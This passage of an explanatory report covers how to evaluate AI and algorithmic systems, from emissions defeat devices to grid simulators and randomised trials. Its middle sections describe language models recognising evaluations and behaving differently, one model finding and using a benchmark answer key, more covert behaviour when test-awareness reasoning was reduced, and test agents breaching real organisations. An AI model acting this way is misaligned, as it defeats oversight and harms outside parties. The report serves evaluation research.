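Thompson and colleagues could rule out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road tests started with warm engines, which should have made emissions lower than in the laboratory. One car emitted more NOx while cleaning its particle filter, but the increase was 19% to 90%, too small to explain a factor of 15. They still limited their conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters. The EPA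 formally accused Volkswagen in September 2015, 16 months after the study, and the company then admitted that 11 million vehicles had the software.

The road test worked because it measured the outcome people cared about while the cars were in ordinary use. The researchers did not need to read the software, guess how it recognised a test, or even suspect that it did. Their measurements could not prove intent, since badly designed emissions controls might have produced similar figures. They also had the advantage of a legal limit on something an instrument can measure. The invented city is in a similar position with pedestrians' waits, which it can time at the kerb, but no instrument can directly measure a toll bonus.

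The gap between laboratory and road emissions extended well beyond one company. Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *New study quantifies global health environmental impacts* reports that light-duty diesels in real use emitted an average of 2.3 times the NOx limits, and attributes 11,400 deaths in the EU to excess NOx from diesel vehicles of all kinds.

*The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) reports that the EU added an on-road NOx test, required member states to test cars already in circulation, and allowed third parties to run their own tests. The auditors credit the road test with a significant fall in diesel cars' NOx emissions, but they warn that manufacturers may tune cars to the conditions the test covers and leave emissions high in other conditions. To guard against this, they suggest also testing cars in circulation under those other conditions.

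### Which systems this concerns

A fixed scoring formula cannot detect a test, so a benefit claim with the same entries gets the same score whether a claimant or a tester submits it. But the formula's owner can still tune it to a test if they know the contents in advance. Cars show how far such tuning can go, even when nothing in the car detects the test. The European Court of Auditors cites an estimate that official carbon dioxide figures for new cars fell by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016, while emissions on the road fell by only 9%. An auditor of a scoring model should therefore use cases the owner has not seen, or results from real decisions, such as DWP's referral ratios, which come from a year of actual claims.

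Conventional control software can contain a rule that detects a test, as Volkswagen's did, and an engineer who has the code may find that rule. A controller that learned from data can also behave differently in a test because the test traffic differs from traffic on the street. This can happen even if nobody intended it and the controller did not detect the test.

This problem is harder to deal with in language-model agents. An agent processes everything a tester writes, so it may respond to any differences between a made-up maintenance request and one from an engineer with a broken power transformer.

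### Recognising a test and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not it acts on the difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 language models. They collected 746 model transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, mostly chats and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another.

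The answers were scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model in the study scored higher than the company's older ones.

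These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted, because the researchers asked it directly. They also depend on the models having answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Writing style also complicates the measurement. In a separate experiment, all six models rated real sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than real sessions by other models. The identity of the model that produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would explain none.

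Testing can still expose a model that hides a bad habit during tests if the model sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests. In 100 tests, it would treat about 20 as real use and behave as usual. But a more cautious model, which showed the habit only when it was very confident that it wasn't being tested, could pass all 100.

There is less evidence about whether models act differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reviews several public reports. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a question came from a particular web-research benchmark, found the answer key and used it. In another, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, altered how much a model reasoned about being in a test. The less it reasoned about this, the more often it acted covertly, which is direct evidence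 that recognising a test can change behaviour. However, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, judge that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. Models seem to recognise tests often but act on that recognition much less often, though there are documented cases.

### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

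A model might suspect a test because of what a tester asks it to do, or because the surroundings look fake. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage.

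To isolate the effect of the environment, the researchers took records of their own staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the researchers ran the same tasks in a simulated environment that closely imitated Claude Code. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than random guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time.

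The sabotage scenarios used the same simulated environment, but the models still told them apart from real work. In their reasoning, the models often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes the task was.

The near-chance result is encouraging, but the comparison was not fully controlled. The real sessions all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each judging model had produced the simulated sessions it judged. Given what Li and colleagues found about writing style, this difference could have made the simulated sessions easier or harder to spot.

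A task that makes a system suspect a test can still show how the system behaves in real use, provided the same task also comes up there. Suppose a grid operator's agent suspects a test whenever a request asks it to skip a safety check. If real engineers sometimes send such requests, the agent will suspect a test then too, so its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide. If no engineer would ever send one, the test is much weaker evidence about the agent's ordinary work.

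Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without a reasoning step and 36.3% with one. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without a reasoning step and 17.1% with one. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

### What a test result can still support

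When behaviour in tests and in ordinary use may differ, some claims survive better than others. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

where $P_T$ is how often a behaviour occurs under test conditions and $P_D$ is how often it occurs in deployment, meaning ordinary use. They then sort claims by what a differential does to them. The table applies their categories to the invented city, whose testers have seen the controller favour the toll road in 5% of its decisions.

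| Claim based on the test | What survives if ordinary use differs |
|---|---|
| The controller can favour the toll road | The whole claim, because the testers saw it happen |
| It favours the toll road in 5% of decisions | A rough guide to the rate on the street at best |
| It does so in no more than 10% of decisions | Possibly nothing, despite the reassuring 5% |
| Any claim about the street, if nobody can estimate the differential | No firm conclusion until somebody can |

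The 10% claim can be false. Suppose other evidence suggests that test conditions suppress the behaviour by 20 percentage points, so that $ED = -0.20$. The rate on the street is then $0.05 - (-0.20) = 25\%$, well over the limit the controller seemed to meet.

Evaluators should compare a system's behavior in test-like cases with its behavior in ordinary ones, because averaging the results can hide the difference no matter how many tests they run. For example, if one model misbehaves in every test-like case and never in ordinary ones, and another misbehaves half the time in both, each will misbehave in 50% of cases on an even mixture of the two.

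Vishwarupe and colleagues did not measure a differential, so their scheme depends on someone else supplying one. Its practical lesson is that finding a fault is usually stronger evidence than finding none. A supplier that says its agent "passed" should also state the test conditions.

### Making the test more realistic

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried this with Petri, the automated auditing program, in which a language model plays the user and simulates the computer systems around the model under test. At each step, they had this simulator draft several actions, then revise them after a copy of the model under test criticised them. The copy then picked the revised draft that looked most like real use.

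To measure how realistic the tests were, researchers showed another copy of the model a test transcript and a real one, and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the test transcript half the time.

| Model under test | Test judged more realistic, ordinary Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
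| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The method helped with every model, but all four figures are still far below 50%. Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the model inside the real software it would use for coding. On 24 coding scenarios, this raised the figure from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The improvements for three other models were too small to distinguish from chance.

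The criticism and revision used roughly as much computing as letting the simulator run for 235 turns instead of 30. When the researchers used a similar amount on longer tests instead, they found more worrying behaviour, but in less realistic conditions. Making a test more realistic also tends to make it less faithful to its purpose. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the tests followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The model under test also helps to design its own test, so it could interfere, though the researchers saw no sign that any model had tried.

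Even when the simulator started from the opening message of a real coding session, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked out the real version more than 80% of the time, whichever of the two techniques the researchers used. This looks much worse than Souly and colleagues' result with older models. The comparison is loose because the set-ups differed, but newer models may well be better at telling real sessions from simulated ones.

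More realistic tests also found different faults. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when the harm was stated openly, but it sometimes went along with harm buried in routine work, even after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5, by contrast, behaved better in the realistic tests. A utility that tests its maintenance agent only with blatant requests could therefore judge the agent to be safer or less safe than it is.

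### Replaying real work

Testers can also start from real records instead of inventing scenarios. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two such methods. One replays a real session with an agent and adds the test question at the end. The other, from OpenAI, takes the opening of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model write the next reply. In the OpenAI work, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use.

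Replay does not remove every trace of the original model. Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of real conversations and had another model rewrite them. The original model's identity still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in the ratings, and this share did not fall steadily as they replaced more messages.

The main drawback of replay is that it needs real records, which for a benefits office contain claimants' private details. A new service has no records. Replay also becomes less reliable as soon as the system does something that did not happen originally. If an agent asks a colleague a question that nobody asked at the time, the tester has to invent the answer. A scoring formula avoids this problem because each past claim can go through it unchanged. The problem is severe for a traffic controller, since recorded cars do not respond to new signals, so the city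 needs a simulator.

### Checking without notice

Unannounced checks on a system in service come closest to what the West Virginia researchers did. The city could send staff to time pedestrians' waits on ordinary days, without telling the supplier when or where. A grid operator could have an engineer redo a random sample of its agent's finished decisions. Because the operator chooses the sample after the decisions are made, nothing in the original requests can reveal which ones will be checked.

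The measured evidence for this approach comes from cars, not AI. In cars, it exposed emissions many times the legal limit. It is also expensive: the European Court of Auditors expected high costs to limit independent testing of cars, and redoing engineering decisions takes up engineers' time. A sample of ordinary work will seldom contain a rare trigger, and it cannot show how an agent would handle an emergency that has not happened yet. The approach also detects harm only after it has affected someone.

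### Changing only the cues

A tester can also run the same task twice, once with signs of a test and once without, and compare the results. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend removing suspected cues one at a time to see which matter. The OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment applied a similar method to the model's reasoning. It showed that awareness of being tested affected the measured rate of covert behaviour, but it did not establish the rate in real use.

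Smaller differences in behaviour take more runs to detect. Suppose the invented city also has a language-model assistant that recommends repair contractors. It favours the supplier's affiliate in 2% of cases when the request mentions an audit and in 8% when it does not. About 200 runs of each kind would give the city an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the rates were 2% and 3%, it would need about 3,800 of each.

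A clear change in the assistant's behavior when the tester removes signs of a test would be strong evidence that it responds to them. Finding no change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the assistant may be responding to a cue that no human noticed, or to several cues that must be removed together before its behavior changes. A test can still differ from ordinary use even if it no longer mentions an audit.

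Developers can also try to train a model to rely less on cues that distinguish tests from deployment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, did this with models whose weights are public. The training reduced misbehaviour that depended on those cues, with no measurable loss of usefulness, but Santos-Grueiro warns that the training is not guaranteed to eliminate it. A city that buys a model trained this way would still have to check how it behaves in everyday use.

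## What can simulation and test benches show before launch?

Before launch, when unannounced checks aren't yet possible, a tester can run a system on old records, in a computer model of its surroundings, or on a test bench with some real equipment. These methods differ mainly in how much of the surroundings can respond to the system's actions.

### Replaying old records

In replay, a model runs on past records, which don't change in response to its outputs. A benefits office can run a new fraud model on 100,000 past claims and count how many people in each age group it would refer, without delaying anyone's payments. Before launch, such a count could show a disparity between age groups like the one in DWP's model.

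The records cannot show what would have happened after a different decision. If the office paid a claim without checking it, nobody knows what a check would have found. For the same reason, simple replay does not work for a traffic controller.

### Estimating results from old decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would have done. It works only where the old policy sometimes made the choices the new one would make. Suppose an office checked 10% of a certain kind of claim, chosen at random, and a new policy would check 50%. The records contain a smaller share of checked claims than the new policy would produce, so the analyst weights each checked claim by 5 (0.5 ÷ 0.1) and each unchecked claim by about 0.56 (0.5 ÷ 0.9).

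When a system makes many decisions in a row, these weights multiply. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the old policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the same for the new policy. With $n$ recorded sequences of $T$ decisions, and a result $R_i$ for each sequence, the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

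This is right on average if the old policy gave some chance to every action the new one might take, and if the recorded situation includes everything that influenced the old choice. A caseworker who checked claims on an unrecorded hunch breaks the second condition.

Even when both hold, the product can make the estimate useless. Suppose the old controller at one junction tossed a coin between two timing plans every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and the new one picks the first plan with probability $p$. For one decision, the average squared weight is

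$$c = 2p^2 + 2(1-p)^2$$

and for a whole day it is $c^{288}$. Dividing the number of recorded days by $c^{288}$ gives a rough idea of how many days of direct trial the records are worth.

| How often the new controller picks the first plan | What a year of records is worth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 365 days |
| 52% | 230 days |
| 55% | 21 days |
| 60% | Less than seven minutes |

In the last row, the weights still average 1, but almost all of that average comes from days so unusual that a year's records probably contain none of them. The estimate will usually be far too low and occasionally far too high. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate steadier but introduces a bias.

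Most cities could not get even this far, because their signal timings are fixed rather than randomized. If the old plan never gave pedestrians a longer green, $\mu$ is zero for that choice and the records contain no data on its effects. The method suits a benefits office much better, since the office makes roughly one decision per claim and can send some claims for checking at random. In either case, the method can estimate only outcomes that somebody recorded, so reweighting cannot recover pedestrians' waits if the cameras pointed at vehicles.

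### A simulated power grid

A simulated environment responds to the AI's actions according to rules the simulator's makers wrote. Engineers often call a simulator a digital twin if they use current data to keep it matched to one real system. A twin of a road network that reproduces last year's queues is accurate for the old signal timings, but this is weaker evidence that it will be accurate for new timings, which may push traffic onto streets where nobody checked the model.

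Power grids are a well-documented example. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage network, helped organise a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, held annually from 2019 to 2023 according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). Each team submitted a program that controlled a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The program could connect or disconnect lines, rearrange the connections inside substations and change the output of power stations. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects itself and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too. A series of these failures can cause a large blackout.

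The first power-network competition rewarded spare capacity on the lines (*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, 2019). The 2020 edition scored operating costs. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a scale that gives −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing nothing, 80 for completing the scenario, and 100 for cutting operating costs by a further 20%. The organisers tested each program on 24 weeks that its makers had not seen, two from each month. One track had an automated opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, and the other had a share of renewable energy that differed from anything in the training data.

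A team from Baidu, the Chinese technology company, won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51. The organisers' own rule-based program scored about 25 on the first track. An average of 59 means the winner probably failed to get through several of the 24 weeks. That would be alarming in a control room, though the organisers had picked the weeks to include the problems that operators find difficult.

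By 2022 the simulated grid had grown from 20 lines to 186, with 91 "loads", the points where users draw electricity from the network. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) lists three costs in that year's score: the energy lost as heat in the lines, the cost of the program's own actions and, after a blackout, the electricity left unsupplied multiplied by its current price.

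That last cost matters most for side effects. It puts the same price on an undelivered megawatt-hour whether a hospital or a car park went without it. The simulation also ends as soon as any demand goes unmet, and the program has no action for cutting off some users to keep power on for the rest. In a real emergency, operators may have to decide whose power goes off. The competition doesn't test that decision, so a high score is not evidence of how a program would make it. RAND's hypothetical system, which diverts energy away from older homes, could not show that behavior here because the simulated grid has no homes.

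*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the third-placed program in 2022 involved no learning, and that the 2023 winner combined a trained program with conventional optimisation. If conventional software does nearly as well as a neural network, a utility could reasonably prefer it because an engineer can read its objective.

A simulator also makes it easy to try thousands of candidates and keep the best. Selecting this way inflates the winner's score, as it does when choosing the best of 1,000 timing policies.

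### Searching for failures

Random simulation runs mostly cover ordinary days. Suppose a pedestrian in the invented city's eastern district gets stuck for five minutes only when six independent mishaps coincide, each with a one in ten chance. That happens in one run in a million, so a tester who picks days at random will probably never see it.

Adaptive stress testing looks for such cases deliberately. A second program controls the simulator's random events, such as a stalled bus or a broken detector, and uses reinforcement learning to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure:

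$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

Here $x_t$ is the event at time $t$ and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is its probability in the simulator's current state. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search program is heavily penalized for choosing an improbable event. The program also gets partial credit for near misses. If five mishaps produce a four-minute wait, the partial credit favors keeping those five and looking for a sixth, whereas random sampling would start over.

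*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In encounters with one intruding aircraft and with several, the search found these events significantly more often than random simulation did, and the ones it found were more probable. The search needed control over the simulator's randomness but not access to the system's internal state, so a city could use the same approach on a controller whose supplier keeps the code secret.

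*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel et al., 2020) describes a later version that runs two systems through the same events and looks for failures that occur in only one of them. This suits the problem of side effects well, because one system can be the baseline. The city could search for the most likely day on which the new controller would strand pedestrians but the old fixed timings would not.

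The search does not estimate how often failures happen overall, and finding none does not prove there are none. Its likelihood estimates come from the simulator's probabilities, which may be guesses. Somebody also has to define what counts as a failure. Collision distances are easy to specify, but the search won't look for a pedestrian waiting five minutes unless somebody lists that as a failure.

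The competition's line-cutting opponent was a cruder version of this method because it followed a fixed rule and did not learn where the controller was weak. Even so, Marot and colleagues report that training against an opponent made programs more robust and improved their scores.

### Proving that something cannot happen

According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can change their behavior. The guidebook recommends formal methods as a complement to physical tests. One such method, formal verification, mathematically proves that a system meets a written requirement for every input in a stated range, including rare inputs that a test sample would miss.

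Engineers can prove that conventional signal software will never give two conflicting streams of traffic a green light together. Such proofs are harder for neural networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, built for a drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. They proved, for example, that nearly all of these networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. The method also found inputs that violated some other requirements, which is just as useful. Language models are vastly larger, and nobody can yet prove much of practical interest about a whole one.

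A city can avoid the problem of size by verifying a much smaller program. Suppose the optimiser proposes signal timings, and a few lines of separate code give pedestrians a green light whenever someone has waited 120 seconds. Engineers need to verify only those lines, and the limit then holds whatever the optimiser proposes. But the code limits only the longest wait, so if longer pedestrian waits speed up the cars, the optimiser may well keep everybody waiting 119 seconds.

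Formal verification can also check for hidden objectives directly. If the controller is simple enough, an engineer may be able to prove that relabelling the toll road as a free road never changes its timings. Such a proof would be stronger evidence than trying the swap on 1,000 days. But it would cover only the label, and a controller could still recognise the road by its position on the map.

Every such proof depends on assumptions that testers must check by other means. The installed software must be the version the engineers verified, and the push buttons and clocks must work. Proving any claim about collisions or queues also requires equations for how aircraft or drivers move, and those equations may be wrong. A claim like "congestion will fall by 12%" depends so heavily on drivers' decisions that a proof of it would mean very little.

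### Test benches with real equipment

Hardware benches replace part of the simulation with real equipment. Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes an AI controller that coordinates solar panels, batteries and other devices to hold a local grid's voltage near its target. The team began with a simulation, then connected the controller to commercial inverters, which link panels and batteries to the grid, while a computer simulated the rest of the network.

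The engineer Rachid Darbali-Zamora said that simulations do not really capture communication problems. The team could see on the test bench how the controller performed when messages arrived late or data links slowed down. A simulated city in which every detector reports instantly would not reveal the same kind of fault.

The team then moved to two sites in Lubbock, Texas, and compared a whole day with the controller on to a whole day with it off. Voltage there usually runs about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target. Two days are very little evidence, because they may have differed in weather or demand. The comparison measured only voltage, so it could not have detected effects on anything else.

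### The American energy test beds

In April 2026, the US Department of Energy's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched Mjölnir, a test bed for utilities and their suppliers. Users upload an AI model and run attacks on it. According to CESER (2026), the results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal sensitive data, and how it performs when something else has failed. Users can also measure how much more robust one model is than another. These tests cover only attacks from outside, so a model that resists them all could still have a hidden objective given to it by its supplier.

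Idaho National Laboratory runs a programme called TAIGR (Testing for AI Grid Resilience) and a related project called AMARANTH. The laboratory has its own full-scale test grid, which can operate at up to 138 kilovolts, so engineers can let an AI controller make real mistakes without causing a public blackout. Huffman's *TAIGR* (2025) described a voluntary programme whose working groups had yet to develop the test procedures. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), a white paper from the same laboratory by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, warned that there was no standardised way to test AI for safe use on the grid under all scenarios.

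In July 2026, CESER and Livermore released Stormbreaker, which is for language models and agents. CESER (2026) names two methods. "Configuration transfer" changes one or more components of a system, such as its instructions, prompts, skills, tools or environment, and measures the effect. "Limit discovery" makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails.

Changing one component at a time makes it easy to see what caused a difference. This would suit a test for a hidden preference, where only the contractor's name changes. But it can miss failures that need two changes together, such as a new tool that is harmless until combined with a new instruction to use it without asking. With four options for each of Stormbreaker's five example components, there are 1,024 combinations. Starting from one configuration and changing a single component each time covers 16 of them. A different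 set of 16, chosen with a standard statistical design, includes every pair of options from different components at least once. It would expose more of these combined failures with the same number of tests, although finding the cause of each would take longer.

The results of limit discovery also need careful interpretation. If an agent copes with two broken power lines but fails with three, the operator still has to know how often three lines break at once. The test's designer also ranks the cases by difficulty, so an agent might fail on some cases that people find easy.

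These accounts of Mjölnir, TAIGR, AMARANTH and Stormbreaker include no results on how any AI system performed. Stewart and colleagues rank possible uses of AI, with autonomous grid control as the most dangerous and predictive maintenance as the least, but they based the ranking on their judgement of the consequences, not on tests.

More published work comes from academic benchmarks. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language-model agent can carry out an engineering study from start to finish, including choosing tools and running simulators. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026) keeps the model fixed and varies the software and support around it, much as configuration transfer would. *RestoreBench* (2026) asked seven language models to repair grid cases in which the standard power-flow calculation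 finds no solution. Agents with tools generally succeeded more often than plain chatbots, but adding more agents often raised the cost without consistently improving the results.

In *RestoreBench*, however, each configuration ran only once. A model that would succeed half the time can look identical to one that would always succeed after a single run. The whole evaluation cost about $978 in fees to the models' providers, so running everything ten times would have cost under $10,000. A utility about to put an agent in its control room could easily afford that.

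### Keeping a test inside the test bench

A test can cause real harm if the AI can reach systems outside the test environment. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests in misconfigured environments. OpenAI found that supposedly isolated agents in one of its own evaluations had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A utility should therefore test the isolation before testing the agent. People who did not set up the test bench should confirm that it has no route to live equipment, the internet or working passwords. Someone should also watch for traffic leaving the bench and have the authority to stop the test. Telling an agent that its surroundings are simulated does not protect any real systems it can reach. Purpose-built facilities help. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *security of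 artificial intelligence* describes an isolated cyber range where the laboratory's researchers can safely attack AI models.

### People missing from the model

The main weakness of all these methods is that a simulator can show side effects only on the things it contains. Grid simulators contain lines, generators and loads. A single load might represent a town of 20,000 homes, and the simulator records its demand in megawatts, but not which homes have electric heating or who depends on a breathing machine.

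The gap also appears in how people judge the results. Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of a failure by the size and length of the outage, the danger to life, the cost and several other criteria, including customer satisfaction. None of these criteria covers who lost power. Outages that always hit the same poor district would rate much the same as others of equal size and length. They say that their list is not exhaustive and that users may prefer other criteria, so a utility could add one for who lost power.

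A test could also measure which groups of people lose power, and for how long. A utility knows which streets each part of its network supplies, and it could link those streets to census data and its own register of customers with medical equipment. Each simulated outage would then give the hours without power for each group, and an adaptive stress test could search for the most likely week in which one group loses power for far longer than the others. This would not require changes to the simulator or the controller.

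Simulating how people respond is harder. If the invented city puts pedestrians into its simulator, it will learn before launch that waits at the eastern crossings get longer. To estimate how many people will then cross on red or give up walking to the shops, the city has to assume how people respond to a long wait, and the results will reproduce that assumption.

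## What does a trial on real people add?

A trial uses the system on some real people and compares them with others, so testers can observe how people respond instead of assuming it. How much testers learn and how much risk those people face both depend on the trial's design.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a system runs on live data, but its outputs have no effect. The invented city could feed live traffic readings to its new controller and log the timings it would have chosen, while the old system kept running the lights. A benefits office could score every new claim and hide the scores from its staff. Unlike a replay of old records, shadow mode uses current claims and readings from detectors with their current faults, so it can reveal late data, crashes and changes in the mix of claimants since the training data was collected.

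Shadow mode cannot show how people respond to a system, because its output changes nothing for them. Drivers, for example, won't change route to avoid a queue that appears only in the system's log. It also can't show what staff would do with the output. Testers can therefore learn fairly little about a traffic controller this way, as with replay, but they can learn a lot about a benefit score if somebody investigates the claims it would have flagged and a random sample of the rest.

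### Pilots and before-and-after comparisons

A limited pilot uses the system for real, but only in a few places or for a short time. Los Angeles County (2022) piloted a risk tool for child-welfare investigations in three regional offices, starting in August 2021. A pilot is good at exposing gross failures and practical problems, but weaker at measuring effects. If one of three offices gets a new manager the month the tool launches, nobody can separate the manager's effect from the tool's.

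Before-and-after comparisons have a similar problem. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, evaluated its child-welfare screening tool with an interrupted time series, in which analysts project the trend from before the launch and treat any departure from it as the tool's effect. If the law changed at the same time, this method would attribute the effects of that change to the tool as well. The *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) acknowledges that the method is less robust than a randomised trial.

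### Two randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns the system by lottery, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. In the invented city, such a trial could show that the controller causes the extra toll-road traffic, but not whether anybody intended it.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran such a trial in a Colorado county, where teams of social workers have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate a reported family. For a random set of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities would take a child into foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Children whose households had a score available later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families with or without the score.

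The injury figures came from hospital records that the tool's developers did not have. This matters because a score can predict an agency's own past decisions very well without protecting any children. Each household stayed in the same trial group if somebody reported it again. Grimon and Mills contrast this with a trial at another agency, which randomly assigned the tool by team and day, so families with repeated reports became more likely to get the tool at some point.

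The teams investigated more of the children who later came to harm, but not more of the children with high scores, so they were not simply following the score. Their notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to recent changes in a family's circumstances. An offline test of the score's accuracy could not have found this. Because the result depends on both the tool and the teams using it, it may not carry over to an office where one tired person decides alone. The statistical evidence is moderate. The improvement on a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit had a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

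Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, tested software that recommends which of Switzerland's 26 cantons a refugee should live in. The trial included about 2,000 cases, each an individual or a family, between January 2020 and June 2023. Half got a recommendation meant to maximise employment, and the other half got one drawn at random within the same kind of quotas. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which kind of recommendation a case had received, and the officers followed 97% of the recommendations.

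Adults in the control group worked in 22.3% of months over their first three years. The software raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 4.33. The gain was 3.9 points for people placed in 2022 and 2023, but there was no clear effect for those placed in 2020 and 2021, probably because the software had learned from the labour market before the pandemic. The researchers had warned of this in their plan but had not specified the comparison between years in advance, and some of them had devised the method, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

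Bansak and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of employment in the two groups, and the software's group did at least as well at almost every point. Some refugees could still have done worse under the software's placements, because the distribution stays the same if one refugee gains steady work and another loses the same amount. The main outcomes were also all about work, so a family that found jobs but lived far from anyone who spoke its language would count as a success.

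### When the comparison group changes too

A randomised trial assumes that treating one person or area does not affect the others. Spillovers, which are effects on people who were not treated, break this assumption, and they are common in traffic.

Suppose the invented city switches on the controller in half its districts. Average delay there falls from 50 seconds to 45. But some drivers now avoid those districts and crowd into the others, where delay rises from 50 seconds to 53. The trial shows a benefit of 8 seconds, but 3 of those seconds are delay added in the untreated districts. If the districts carry equal traffic, the city's average has fallen by only 1 second, from 50 to 49, and the people living in the untreated half are worse off.

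Randomising single junctions would be worse still, because neighbouring junctions handle the same cars a minute apart. The city should randomise whole districts with as little through traffic between them as possible. It should also measure what happens along the boundaries, where displaced traffic is most likely to turn up. Alternatively, it could switch the whole city between the old and new systems in randomly chosen weeks, though drivers may take longer than a week to change their habits.

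The Swiss trial faced a similar problem, because each canton takes a limited number of refugees. If both groups had drawn on the same places, the software could have assigned its own group to the best ones and left the control group with the rest. Bansak and colleagues therefore gave each group a separate but identical set of quotas, so any gain had to come from better matching of refugees to places. Refugees in the two groups could still compete for the same jobs, but probably did so very little, because the 2,000 cases were spread across the whole country over three and a half years.

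Staff can also carry an effect from one group to the other. The Colorado teams handled families with and without scores, so they may have applied what they learned from the scores to everyone, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. They may also have paid less attention to families without a score, which would make it look more useful than it is. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise single decisions, individual decision-makers or groups of decision-makers, and considers how an algorithm's effect may change with repeated use.

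Researchers can measure a spillover by randomising at two levels. They randomly assign some offices to give the tool to 80% of their staff and others to give it to 20%, then choose at random which staff get it. If staff without the tool decide differently in the 80% offices than in the 20% offices, their colleagues are influencing them. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), this design is standard where researchers expect spillovers, but few studies of people working with algorithms have used it.

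### The price of randomising areas

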